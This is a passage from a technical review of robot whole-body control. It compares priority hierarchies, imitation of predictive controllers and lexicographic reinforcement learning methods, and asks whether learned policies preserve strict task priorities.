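A network can also learn from a controller that already enforces priorities. Jauhri and colleagues recorded 3,000 simulated trajectories per task from an HQP controller on TIAGo++, a two-armed robot with a wheeled base. The tasks were going through a door, opening one drawer while closing another, and opening a cupboard while placing an object inside.

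The controller gave top priority to avoiding self-collision and keeping the joints within their position, speed and acceleration limits. Hand and base tracking shared the next level, and a neutral posture came last. To vary the data, Jauhri and colleagues drew the hand and base weights at random between 0.1 and 5. The hand's weight could therefore vary between trajectories from a fiftieth of the base's to 50 times as much, so the data contained no consistent order of the two for a network to learn.

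Even posture's place in the priority order is uncertain. It also had a random weight, which Jauhri and colleagues say changed its importance relative to tracking. In a strict hierarchy, the weight of the only task on a level has no effect on the solution, so posture was probably weighted against the other tasks rather than given its own level. The data clearly reflect only the priority of constraints over tasks.

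Jauhri and colleagues then used offline reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from recorded data without further trials. They rewarded success, progress in moving the door or drawer, and approaching the target. They trained a Q-function to estimate the value of action sequences, and trained the policy to imitate the recorded sequences, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. No reward term covered collisions or joint limits, so the policy could learn to avoid collisions and stay within joint limits only by staying close to data in which the controller had enforced these constraints.

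The finished policy outputs joint velocities for the whole robot without the HQP controller. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | HQP controller | Plain imitation | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, simulated | 86 | 78 | 98 |
| Drawers, simulated | 68 | 70 | 80 |
| Cupboard, simulated | 52 | 48 | 78 |
| Drawers, real | 52 | 60 | 80 |
| Cupboard, real | 16 | 32 | 68 |

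With 50 simulated and 25 real trials per task, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the improvement on the real cupboard is large. The learned policy overcomes the controller's shortsightedness because its Q-function accounts for later stages of the task.

The tests don't show whether the policy kept the controller's order of priorities. Jauhri and colleagues measured full success, partial success and time, but didn't report the distance to self-collision or violations of the joint limits. A robot can open a cupboard while briefly exceeding a limit that the HQP controller would have enforced. The policy can outperform its teacher because it is free to act differently, but that freedom also allows it to violate the teacher's constraints.

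### Imitating a predictive controller

Researchers who train networks to imitate model predictive control (MPC) have paid more attention to constraints. In *MPC-Net*, Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2019) trained a network to replace the MPC of an earlier ANYmal without an arm. The constraints were that a lifted foot exerts no force and a foot on the ground doesn't move.

Plain imitation penalises two errors of the same size equally, even if one makes a foot slip and the other is harmless. Carius and colleagues instead trained a policy by minimising the control Hamiltonian, which adds up a command's immediate cost, its effect on future costs and a penalty for violating each constraint. The MPC solver computes the weight of each penalty.

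Both networks learned to stabilise the robot in a simplified model, but the plain imitator violated the constraints more. The simplified model did not enforce the laws of contact, so the imitator could break them and still keep the robot stable. In a physics simulator, which does enforce them, the robot tended to fall after a few steps under the imitator's control.

In *Imitation Learning from MPC for Quadrupedal Multi-Gait Control*, Reske, Carius and colleagues (2021) extended the method to several gaits and measured how long the robot stayed up on terrain that was not in the training data. The table gives averages over 50 runs of at most 20 seconds each.

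| Terrain | MPC | Hamiltonian training | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20.0 s | 20.0 s | 20.0 s |
| Rough | 19.2 s | 18.9 s | 6.8 s |
| Very rough | 12.2 s | 10.6 s | 2.6 s |

On flat ground, the three are indistinguishable. During training, plain imitation also seemed to violate constraints only slightly more than the Hamiltonian method, but Reske and colleagues' averages exclude the runs in which the robot fell, where violations were probably worst. In both studies, a separate whole-body controller turned the network's output into motor torques, so the networks never had full control of the robot.

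More recent work on simpler machines shows the same gap between typical and worst-case performance. Guegan and Teo (2026) report in *Behavior Cloning of MPC for 3-DOF Robotic Manipulators* that their network succeeded in 85 per cent of trials with a loose tolerance but lacked precision with a strict one. The network in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) passed 97.99 per cent of 35,000 simulated tests and failed about 700. Better results are possible when the original controller leaves a margin for the network's errors. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the network stayed within a preset error bound and violated no constraint in 100 simulated runs. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists constraint satisfaction despite approximation errors as a research question.

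No published study appears to train a network to imitate an HQP controller and report the error at each priority level, so it is unclear whether the network's errors fall mostly on the lowest-priority tasks, where they do little harm, or spread across all of them.

### Learned and model-based control compared

Direct comparisons give conflicting results on which kind of controller is more accurate. The multi-critic policy had smaller hand errors than the MPC on every trajectory. But in *ReCo*, Sima, Gao and colleagues (2026) retrained three published learned whole-body controllers for a Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot with an arm, and a pure MPC had a lower average position error than any of them on simulated rolling ground. Their own system, which combines a learned walking policy with MPC for the body and arm, reduced the error by a further 28.7 per cent.

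In each paper the researchers' own method performed best, and the two papers used different robots, terrain and trajectories. Sima and colleagues also warn that if a robot falls, its error covers only the time before the fall, so a controller that falls early can look more accurate than it is. A test of priority could borrow their benchmark's practice of running each of 50 hand trajectories twice, once normally and once with a brief push to the body. Their system succeeded in 39 of the normal runs and 36 of the pushed ones.

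The results also depend on the motion. *ZEST* (2026) compares a learned policy with an MPC from Boston Dynamics on a simulated Atlas humanoid. The two were almost equally accurate at walking, but the MPC failed at several motions with complicated contacts, including a dance and a roll on all fours. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) rates model-based control higher for accuracy and reinforcement learning higher for robustness, but notes that numerical comparisons are hard to obtain.

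Almost all these comparisons measure how closely the robot follows a reference. The constraint-enforcement study and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues measure whether the robot stays within limits while it carries out a task. Only Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues hold one of two competing tasks fixed while changing the other, and they don't change it enough to make the two incompatible. Published results therefore can't settle whether end-to-end policies keep high-priority tasks intact when lower-priority tasks conflict with them.

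### A test for priority

A direct test would fix the higher task, vary the lower one and record the worst priority error. For a walking robot with an arm, it could work as follows:

1. Save a set of simulator states, including some with the arm near its limits.
2. From each state, command the hand to stay still and the body to stand still, and record the hand's motion for a few seconds.
3. Return to the same state and repeat the run with many different body commands, including some that would carry the hand's target out of reach.
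4. For each command, subtract the hand's motion in the first run and record the largest difference.
5. Use an optimiser to search for body commands that make this difference larger.
6. Repeat the test with an HQP controller on the same simulated robot.

The subtraction separates interference from ordinary inaccuracy. Suppose the forearm of the two-hinge arm should turn at 1, and the lower task requests u = (a, 0). One policy turns the forearm at 1.03 for every a. Another turns it at 1 + 0.02a. For a between 0 and 1, the second policy is more accurate, with an average error of 0.01 instead of 0.03. But at a = 10 its error is 0.2, all of it caused by the lower task. The first policy's error is still 0.03, because the lower task has no effect on it, so it keeps the priority perfectly.

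Even a correct hierarchy will show some interference on a realistic robot, so the HQP run measures how much comes from the motors and ground contacts. Researchers should also report how the error grows as the lower-priority command gets larger. With an exact projector and enough actuator range, the error doesn't grow.

A search of this kind can find a large priority error but can't prove that no larger one exists. A neural-network verifier might be able to prove that for a single saved state, where only the body command varies. In the multi-critic policy, that command consists of three numbers. The policy network's published layer sizes imply roughly 250,000 parameters, about as many as in the four-input aircraft-taxiing problem from the 2026 verification competition. The proof would bound how far the body command can change the joint targets in one step. Bounding the hand's motion would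 also require a model of the legs' contact with the ground.

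## Can reinforcement learning enforce a strict order of tasks?

Most whole-body policies are trained with weighted rewards, which give only soft priority. Lexicographic reinforcement learning instead ranks the rewards and optimises each one only among the policies that are near-optimal for those ranked above it. Some methods filter every action the agent takes, while others apply the ranking only to training updates. Filtering actions comes much closer to the protection that a projector provides, but it relies on a learned estimate of future rewards and a tolerance that the designer must choose.

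### Why a weighted reward fails

Rietz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that must avoid an obstacle (reward r₁) and reach a goal (reward r₂). Even if the designer trains it on 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂, it may drive into the obstacle, depending on the scale of the two rewards. Suppose a collision gives r₁ = −1, reaching the goal gives r₂ = 20, and the only way to the goal leads through the obstacle. Driving through earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = +1.1, and staying clear earns 0, so the agent learns to collide.

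The agent may drive through the obstacle even when a safe detour exists, because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. If γ = 0.99, a direct route of 20 steps with a collision at step 10 earns 2 × 0.99²⁰ − 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.82. A detour of 120 steps earns 2 × 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.60, so the agent still drives through the obstacle.

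A larger weight on task 1 would fix the version without a detour. The ratio of the weights is 9 to 1, and with any ratio above 20 to 1 the collision would lower the weighted return. A large enough weight recovers the strict order in every problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and for any weights, at least one of them maximises the weighted sum. Let g be the smallest amount by which a deterministic policy that is not optimal for task 1 falls short of the best return on that task, and let D be the largest difference between two policies' returns on task 2. If the ratio of the weights exceeds D/g, no gain on task 2 can make up for a loss on task 1.

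This helps little in practice, because the designer does not know g in advance and g can be tiny. If motor noise gives the route to the goal a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, g is 0.001 and the ratio has to exceed 20/0.001 = 20,000. At that ratio, a 0.1 per cent error in the network's estimate of the collision penalty is as large as the whole value of the goal.

With continuous actions there may be no smallest loss of safety, since the robot can always pass the obstacle slightly closer. The gain per unit of loss can then grow without limit, as in the one-variable example of soft priority, in which case no finite weight gives the strict order. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that there is in general no straightforward way to write a single reward that never favours the less important objective.

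### Action indifference spaces

A null-space projector uses a task's Jacobian to find the motions that leave the task unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the Q-function can serve a similar purpose. The Q-function of task i, Qᵢ(s, a), is the expected discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Actions with nearly the same Q-value are nearly equally good for the task in the long run, so a lower-priority task may choose among them.

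Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an indicator for each task:

cᵢ(s, a) = 1 if max Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ εᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The maximum is over all actions a′, and εᵢ is a tolerance that the designer sets. The actions with cᵢ = 1 form the action indifference space of task i in state s. (The 2022 paper by Rietz and colleagues has the inequality with the opposite sign, which, taken literally, would admit every bad action.)

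Suppose a wall lies between a mobile robot and its goal. Q₁ scores the robot's four possible actions on avoiding collisions, Q₂ scores them on reaching the goal, and ε₁ = 1.

| Action | Q₁ | Loss against the best Q₁ | Permitted | Q₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −10 | 10 | No | 8 | 0 |
| Right | −0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 6 | 73% |
| Left | −0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | 5 | 27% |
| Back | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0.5% |

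The last column uses the 2023 paper's rule, which draws a permitted action with probability proportional to exp(Q₂). Without the filter, the robot would drive forward 84 per cent of the time, but with it that probability stays at zero even if Q₂ rises from 8 to 8,000. No weighted sum has this property, but a projector does, since it protects task 1 however large u is.

The earlier paper proposed a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a filter of this kind. Q₂ would be multiplied by the weight and then added to Q₁. The weight depends on the slope and curvature of Q₁ and shrinks wherever an action is far from a peak of Q₁. Rietz and colleagues expected this to work even when the lower task directly opposes the upper one. But the weight only approaches zero, so a large enough Q₂ could still have overridden it, which the indicator prevents.

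### Prioritised soft Q-decomposition

The 2023 method, prioritised soft Q-decomposition (PSQD), combines n tasks into a single Q-function:

Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a).

An action that every higher task permits has exactly the value Qₙ gives it, because ln 1 = 0. If any higher task forbids the action, its value is minus infinity, because ln 0 is minus infinity, and its probability is zero.

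PSQD builds on soft Q-learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. The bonus makes the agent discover as many near-optimal actions as possible, whereas an ordinary algorithm may settle on one good action and learn little about the others. Each near-optimal action the agent discovers is another option for the lower-priority tasks.

Training and use proceed as follows:

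1. The designer trains a Q-function and a sampling network, which proposes actions, for each task on its own, without any restrictions.
2. The Q-function of task 1 stays fixed from then on. The designer chooses ε₁, which determines c₁.
3. The algorithm deletes every recorded step of task 2 in which the agent took an action that c₁ forbids.
4. It retrains Q₂ on the remaining data. When it computes the value of the next state, it considers only the actions that c₁ permits, so Q₂ comes to reflect what the agent can achieve under the restriction.
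5. It fixes Q₂, computes c₂ and repeats the procedure for task 3 within the actions that both c₁ and c₂ permit, and so on down the list.
6. To act, the agent draws candidate actions from the sampling networks, rejects those with any cᵢ = 0, and picks one of the rest with a probability proportional to exp(Qₙ).

The higher tasks' sampling networks are useful in the last step because they mostly generate actions that are good for those tasks. Actions sampled uniformly at random would rarely fall inside the indifference space when the action has many dimensions.

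The tasks must be trained in order because separately trained Q-functions may be incompatible. Rietz and colleagues give the example of three tasks that reward moving left, moving right and moving up. When the first two are trained separately, their Q-functions rank opposite actions highest, so their indifference spaces may not overlap, which would leave no actions available for the third task. After retraining, the second Q-function's best actions lie inside the first task's indifference space. The agent then moves left within the tolerance and uses any remaining freedom to move up.

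### Simulated tests

Rietz and colleagues first tested PSQD on an agent that moves in two dimensions. Its higher-priority task was to avoid an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U, and its lower-priority task was to reach the top of the map. When they combined the two separately trained Q-functions without retraining, the agent never collided but sometimes got stuck inside the U, just as a null-space controller does. After they retrained Q₂, the agent drove out and around the obstacle, and its returns were about as good as those of a reference motion planner. Data recorded during the separate training were enough for the retraining, so the agent did not need to explore the combined environment.

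They then compared PSQD with five alternatives. Two were standard algorithms, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation, with an extra term that kept the new policy close to the obstacle-avoiding one. Two others added the tasks' Q-functions together. The fifth was PSQD with its filter replaced by a penalty of 100 for each forbidden action. Only the full PSQD kept collisions at zero while it learned the lower task. Several of the others reached the goal faster because they went through the obstacle. The fifth alternative's failure is the most informative, because it used the same indicator c₁ as PSQD and differed only in penalising forbidden actions instead of excluding them.

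A weakness of the comparison is that Rietz and colleagues built the alternatives themselves from general-purpose algorithms, because they believed no existing lexicographic method could handle continuous actions.

A second test used a simulated Franka arm whose actions set nine joint positions. The top task gave a penalty of 10 at every step in which a joint was inside a red block, and the lower task gave a bonus of 100 for reaching a target with the hand. An agent that maximised the sum of the two Q-functions moved through the block. PSQD avoided the block even before retraining and reached the target more efficiently afterwards. This shows that the filter can work in nine dimensions, where it is impossible to list all the actions. But the top reward checks only the positions of the joints, so a link could cross the block between two joints without penalty, and the filter would not prevent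 it.

### How much the tolerance can cost

Each permitted action may give up as much as ε on the higher task, and these losses can add up. Let Q₁* be the exact Q-function of the policy that is best for task 1. A permitted action loses at most ε compared with the best action, assuming that the agent behaves optimally for task 1 afterwards. But the agent may lose another ε at the next step, which counts for γε, and so on. The total loss in return is at most

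ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10. If a collision carries a penalty of 1, the bound allows a loss equal to ten immediate collisions.

This bound assumes that the filter uses the exact Q₁*, computed without the bonus for varied actions. If the filter uses another policy's Q-function, the same bound limits the loss relative to that policy, which may itself be far from the best. PSQD's soft Q-functions include the bonus, so the bound does not apply to them unchanged. If a network's estimates of Q₁* are off by up to η, an action that passes the filter can lose up to ε + 2η, because the estimate may be too low for the best action and too high for the chosen one. With η = 0.05, the limit of 10 becomes 20.

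Such losses can take the form of collisions when the robot's motion is hard to predict. If an action is certain to cause a collision with a penalty of 1, and a safe alternative exists, the action's loss is about 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 excludes it. An action with a 10 per cent chance of the same collision has a loss of 0.1, so the tolerance allows it. A robot that takes such an action at each of 50 steps has a 99.5 per cent chance of colliding at least once.

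Choosing a smaller tolerance reduces the risk but can leave the lower task with nothing to do. Rietz and colleagues trained the lower task in the plane with eight tolerances:

| Tolerance ε₁ | Obstacle avoidance | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal, without collisions | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Agent moves through the obstacle | Optimal |

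A tolerance of 3.98 should still have excluded any avoidable step into the obstacle if the Q-values were exact, because each step inside it carries a penalty of at least 10. Errors in the learned Q-function may therefore have contributed to those collisions.

Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the tolerances by hand is a limitation. They suggest inspecting the Q-function in important states and choosing ε so that it excludes the undesired actions. This works for states the designer thinks of, but it has to be done separately for each task because every tolerance is on the scale of its own Q-function. In *LPPG-RL* (2026), Qiu, Wang and colleagues criticise PSQD on this point and argue that it can fail when the tasks' Q-values differ in scale. They also say that it relies on a computationally intensive grid search to estimate values for continuous actions.

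The guarantee depends on the search because the filter compares each action with the best one the search finds. If the search misses the best action, it underestimates the maximum, and the filter admits actions it should reject.

PSQD has a convergence theorem, but it applies only to the lower task. Given the higher tasks' indifference spaces and finitely many permitted actions, repeated exact updates provably find the best policy for the lower task within those spaces. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the higher task is protected, which depends entirely on whether Q₁ is right. With neural networks and continuous actions, the updates are approximations, so even the result for the lower task no longer follows.

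### What enforces the order at run time

The agents in these experiments kept rejecting forbidden actions after training. In the plane, the agent had no policy network and drew its actions directly from the filtered distribution. On the arm, the networks proposed actions and the filter removed the forbidden ones before the agent chose.

The filter therefore enforces the order, and the network for the lower task does not have to. Whatever parameters Q₂ has, the agent can't take an action that the learned Q₁ rules out. This is a guarantee by construction in the same sense as for a network that only supplies u to a projector, but it rests on something less certain. The projector needs a correct Jacobian, which an engineer can derive from the robot's geometry and check. The filter needs a correct Q₁, which comes from training and covers the future as well as the present. (Other methods also use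 learned value functions as constraints on a policy's actions.)

PSQD also trains the lower task's sampling network to imitate the filtered distribution. Running this network alone would avoid evaluating several Q-functions for every candidate action, but the network would then be an ordinary learned policy, and its errors could include actions that the filter would have rejected.

The filter gives no protection while the agent is still learning the top task. In these experiments, an unrestricted agent had to learn obstacle avoidance before the lower task could be trained without collisions. For a real robot, someone would have to do that first stage in simulation or accept some damage.

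### Convergence in finite problems

Skalse and colleagues had already proved convergence for a similar filter in problems with finitely many states and actions. Their value-based algorithm keeps a table of Q-values for each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best for the first reward, then narrows these to the ones within τ of the best remaining action for the second, and so on. It applies the same restriction when it updates the tables. The main difference from PSQD is that it has to check every action, which is impossible when actions are continuous.

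The algorithm converges to a policy that respects the strict order exactly, provided that the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions. This last condition presumably refers to actions whose values differ, since ties let the lower tasks influence the choice. Skalse and colleagues admit that nobody can generally know this limit beforehand. For larger tolerances, they prove that the loss on each of the two most important rewards eventually falls to at most τ/(1 − γ), the same form of bound as for the indifference space. They don't prove this for the third reward or any below it.

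A robot that tries every action infinitely often will also try the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms guarantee safety only in the policy that learning converges to, not during learning.

Convergence also depends on the kind of task. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Tercan and Prabhu, identifies a class of problems in which existing thresholded Q-learning methods fail. The class includes a common case in robot control, where the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the path the robot takes.

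### Ordering the training updates

Filtering actions through Q-functions takes a lot of computation when the policy is a large network with continuous outputs. Several methods instead apply the order during training, letting the network learn the lower-priority task only in ways that preserve what it has already learned about the higher-priority one.

Skalse and colleagues' second algorithm of this type first trains the policy on the first reward and records the return it reaches. It then trains on the second reward under the constraint that the first return must stay within a small tolerance of that level. A multiplier enforces the constraint by rising when the first return drops below the allowed minimum and falling when the return is above it. In practice, the algorithm runs all the stages at once, using slower learning rates for the lower-priority rewards.

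At any given moment, this is again a weighted sum, but the algorithm adjusts the weights instead of leaving them to the designer. It inherits the convergence guarantees of the ordinary learning algorithm it builds on. However, the constraint applies only to the average return.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LPPG-RL*, use a projection instead of multipliers. Write φ for the network's parameters and Rᵢ(φ) for the policy's average return on task i. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises Rᵢ fastest. The method computes the gradient of every task and then changes the parameters by αd, where α is the step size and d is the direction closest to the lowest task's gradient that satisfies

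gᵢᵀd ≥ 0

for every task. A direction that satisfies this condition does not lower the return on any task, to first order. Qiu and colleagues also allow a small negative limit, −εᵢ, but set it to zero by default.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters and g₁ = (1, 0). If the lower task's gradient is (−1, 1), following it would lower R₁, so the projection removes the first component and gives d = (0, 1). If the lower task's gradient is (1, 1), it helps both tasks, so the method leaves it unchanged. A null-space projector would remove the first component in both cases, because it removes any change to task 1, even an improvement.

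The projection often leaves a higher task with no improvement, so that task can get stuck before it reaches its optimum. To prevent this, the method picks a random number N for each update and considers only the N most important tasks. The top task therefore regularly gets updates of its own.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to stay inside a map, avoid an obstacle and then reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. Swapping the priorities of the two goals made the agent take a different way around the obstacle. Over ten training runs with one goal, the projection method of Tercan and Prabhu and the multiplier method of Skalse and colleagues achieved higher returns for the goal than *LPPG-RL* but failed to avoid the obstacle. *LPPG-RL* completed all three tasks. It computed its projections in 0.93 milliseconds, while general-purpose solvers took 18 or more,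 but this advantage disappeared with 100 goals.

### Why projecting a gradient does not constrain each action

The condition g₁ᵀd ≥ 0 resembles J₁N₁ = 0, but the projector N₁ acts on every command, whereas the gradient projection acts on every update of the network's parameters and protects only the average return on task 1. The gradient projection is no longer applied after training, so the robot runs an ordinary network whose priority error is J₁e, as it would be after any other training method.

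Like a low training loss, a good average return can hide a large error in a rare state. Suppose task 1 is to turn the forearm of the two-hinge arm at a rate of 1, and its return is minus the average squared error. The arm is in posture A 99 per cent of the time and in posture B 1 per cent. A series of updates reduces the error in A from 0.1 to 0 and raises the error in B from 0 to 0.9. The average squared error falls from 0.0099 to 0.0081, so task 1 has improved by this measure, even though the forearm now turns at 1.9 instead of 1 in posture B.

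Even the average return has only approximate protection, because the condition on d ignores the curvature of R₁. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit change of the parameters, then

R₁(φ + αd) ≥ R₁(φ) + αg₁ᵀd − ½Lα²‖d‖².

The return is guaranteed not to fall if the step size α is at most 2g₁ᵀd/(L‖d‖²), and the convergence theorem in *LPPG-RL* requires the step size to meet this bound for every task. When tasks conflict, which is when priority matters, the projection sets g₁ᵀd to zero, so the theorem permits only a step size of zero and the policy can't make progress.

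Each step the algorithm takes may worsen task 1's objective by up to ½Lα²‖d‖². With L = 1, ‖d‖ = 1 and α = 0.01, that is 0.00005 per update, which is negligible for one update but can add up to 5 over 100,000. Updates for the top task alone can repair such losses, which is another reason for choosing N at random. Tercan and Prabhu's method keeps the update inside a cone around each higher task's gradient. A narrow cone makes g₁ᵀd positive, so the permitted step size is no longer zero, but progress on the lower task is slower.

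The algorithm also has to estimate the gradients from a limited number of trials, so it can only protect a task from changes that show up in those estimates. Qiu and colleagues saw this when they removed the random choice of N. The agent then collected most of its experience near the less important goal, its estimates for the more important one became unreliable, and the projection let through updates it should have blocked. Training ended with a higher return for the less important goal, the reverse of the intended order.

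Qiu and colleagues' complete method also fell slightly short of a perfect score on its top task, staying inside the map, averaging 98 with one goal. They attribute the shortfall to leftover exploration noise, the random variation that a policy adds to its actions in order to learn. A projector would block this noise because it acts on the final command. PSQD also applies its filter after the random draw.

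Like the multiplier method, *LPPG-RL* trains a policy for one fixed order of priority. Qiu and colleagues list changing priorities as future work.

### Ordering the value estimates

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), short for Cholesky-Ordered Projection Q-learning, applies the order at a third point, the estimation of the Q-values. It trains several networks to estimate a safety value and a reward value for each action, and uses the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it keeps picking the action whose estimate happens to be too high, so cautious methods subtract some of the uncertainty from the average estimate. Doing this separately for the two values can make the agent so cautious that it hardly learns.

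Let μ_c and μ_r be the average estimates for safety and reward, σ_c and σ_r their standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between them. When both values have equal weight, COP-Q uses

safety: μ_c − βσ_c/√2

reward: μ_r − β(ρ + √(1 − ρ²))σ_r/√2

where β sets the overall caution. The safety estimate depends only on its own uncertainty. The reward estimate also depends on the correlation, and this one-way dependence is what "ordered" means in the name. In the humanoid test ρ was about −0.41, which for β = 1 reduces the amount subtracted from the reward estimate from 0.71σ_r to 0.36σ_r. The safety estimate stays as cautious as before.

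The policy then maximises the sum of the two estimates, which Li and colleagues state does not itself give safety priority. If an agent's estimates were perfectly accurate, there would be no uncertainty to subtract, and COP-Q would reduce to an ordinary weighted reward. With a penalty of 1 for a collision and a reward of 20 for the goal, the agent would still drive through the obstacle if the collision did not end the episode. For tasks with a limit on the average safety cost, COP-Q uses a multiplier, as Skalse and colleagues do.

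More accurate estimates can still make a robot much safer. Li and colleagues trained four simulated robots and counted how often each one fell in 1,000 test episodes. The averages over ten training runs were:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate for each value | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Separate networks for each value | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Cautious estimate of the sum | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
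| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The improvement for the humanoid is large, but the robot still fell in 3 per cent of episodes, so staying upright was not guaranteed. The "safety" value in this test also included the robot's forward speed, and the "reward" consisted only of a penalty for using the motors. COP-Q therefore put staying upright and walking together above saving energy, without ranking staying upright above walking.

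Li and colleagues also tested that order, using a safety signal that recorded only whether the robot was still upright. Robots trained with COP-Q fell no less often than those trained with the separate-network method, and training became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. Because falls are rare and the signal is otherwise constant, the networks' safety estimates barely differ, and small errors in the estimated correlation have large effects.

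## What does a known projection around a learned policy restore?

In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the network has to learn what the higher-priority task permits. If an engineer can write that task as an equation or inequality, an analytic controller can enforce it whatever the network outputs, and the network only has to learn the lower-priority task. Experiments with such systems since 2018 show how much protection this restores and what its limits are.

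### Exploring inside a null space

A robot that learns by trial and error makes random movements, some of which hit things. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) let a robot explore only with the freedom its higher-priority tasks leave. An engineer specifies those tasks, such as avoiding obstacles and joint limits, and their Jacobians. Hierarchical quadratic programming (HQP) then computes the joint velocities, giving the learned task the lowest priority. The policy for that task is a small network that maps hand position to desired hand velocity. The learning algorithm adds random noise to the network's parameters, runs the robot, and moves the parameters towards the noisy values that earned the highest rewards.

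Lundell and colleagues first compared three hierarchies in simulation, where one arm of a YuMi robot had to reach a target near an obstacle. They ran ten trials for each hierarchy, with up to 300 attempts per trial.

| Tasks above the learned one | Trials with a collision | Trials that learned to reach | Policy parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 747 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0 | 0 | 747 |
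| Obstacle avoidance, hand stays on a plane | 0 | 10 | 98 |

Obstacle avoidance made exploration safe but did not help the robot learn. Adding the plane reduced the search from three dimensions to two, and the robot then needed 84.4 attempts on average. Some of this improvement may come from the noise setting, which was 4 in the first two versions and 0.001 in the third. Even after ten trials without a collision, the collision rate could be as high as 26 per cent per trial (at 95 per cent confidence), so the argument for safety depends mainly on the hierarchy.

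Lundell and colleagues then taught the real robot to grasp two objects. Higher-priority tasks kept the gripper upright, pointed it at the object and held it on an imaginary cylinder around the object. The policy for a soft toy could choose the angle and height of the approach, and it took 39 attempts on average to learn. The policy for a box could choose only the angle, and it took 16.3. All ten trials with each object succeeded. The policies learned quickly because the engineer had built knowledge of how to grasp into the higher-priority tasks, and they don't carry over to an object that has been rotated.

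Yang, Stork and Stoyanov (2021), in *Null space based efficient reinforcement learning with hierarchical safety constraints*, used the same arrangement for several simulated robots and added a penalty whenever the learned task requested a motion that would violate a higher-priority task. They report that the penalty speeds up learning. The projection already blocks these violations, but it also prevents them from affecting the reward. In the two-hinge arm, the requests (1, 1) and (0, 0) produce the same motion and therefore the same reward, so without a penalty nothing discourages the policy from making the first request. The penalty also discourages large requests in forbidden directions, which are harmless only while the projector is exact.

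A projection can also protect the learned task from a lower-priority one. In Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, a policy trained in simulation guides the hand of a Franka arm as it wipes ink off a whiteboard. The policy chooses where the hand should go and how stiffly, and the projected lower task only keeps the arm in a sensible posture. When the controller detects contact with the arm from the joint torques, it also removes the part of the posture task that would push against the contact.

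Zhu and colleagues put a piece of black foam, which the policy had never seen, on the board. The policy sent the arm to the right, into a water bottle someone was holding. The estimated contact torque stayed below 5 newton-metres, compared with 10 for a controller without the contact response. The projection made the collision gentler but did not correct the policy's mistake. When a person pushed the arm during wiping, the hand strayed by less than 1 centimetre instead of 4. Switching between the two controllers made the arm jitter, so Zhu and colleagues required it to stay in contact mode for at least 50 milliseconds.

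### Turning constraints into a surface

HQP handles inequalities by solving optimisations at every step. ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", handles them with simple matrix operations instead. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give its theory. Let the constraint be k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the robot. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining room, and rewrites the constraint as

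k(s) + μ = 0.

The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy this equation form a smooth surface called the constraint manifold. The robot is safe while its pair stays on this surface, and the pair stays there if it moves only along tangent directions.

The slack gets a rate of its own, μ̇ = α(μ)u_μ, where the function α is zero at μ = 0 and grows with μ. The robot moves according to ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u_s, where u_s is the motor command and f is the motion that happens without one. If J_k is the Jacobian of the constraints and A is the diagonal matrix of the values α(μ), the joint effect of both commands on k(s) + μ is given by J_u = [J_kG  A]. The controller then computes

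(u_s, u_μ) = −J_u⁺J_kf − λJ_u⁺(k + μ) + B_uu.

The first term cancels the drift towards or away from the constraints. The second pulls the robot back to the surface if it has left it, at a rate set by λ. In the third, u is the policy's action, and the columns of B_u span the null space of J_u, so J_uB_u = 0. The projector satisfies the same equation in a smaller space. B_u has as many columns as the robot has motor commands, so the policy keeps a full set of actions, and ATACOM only changes what they do near a limit.

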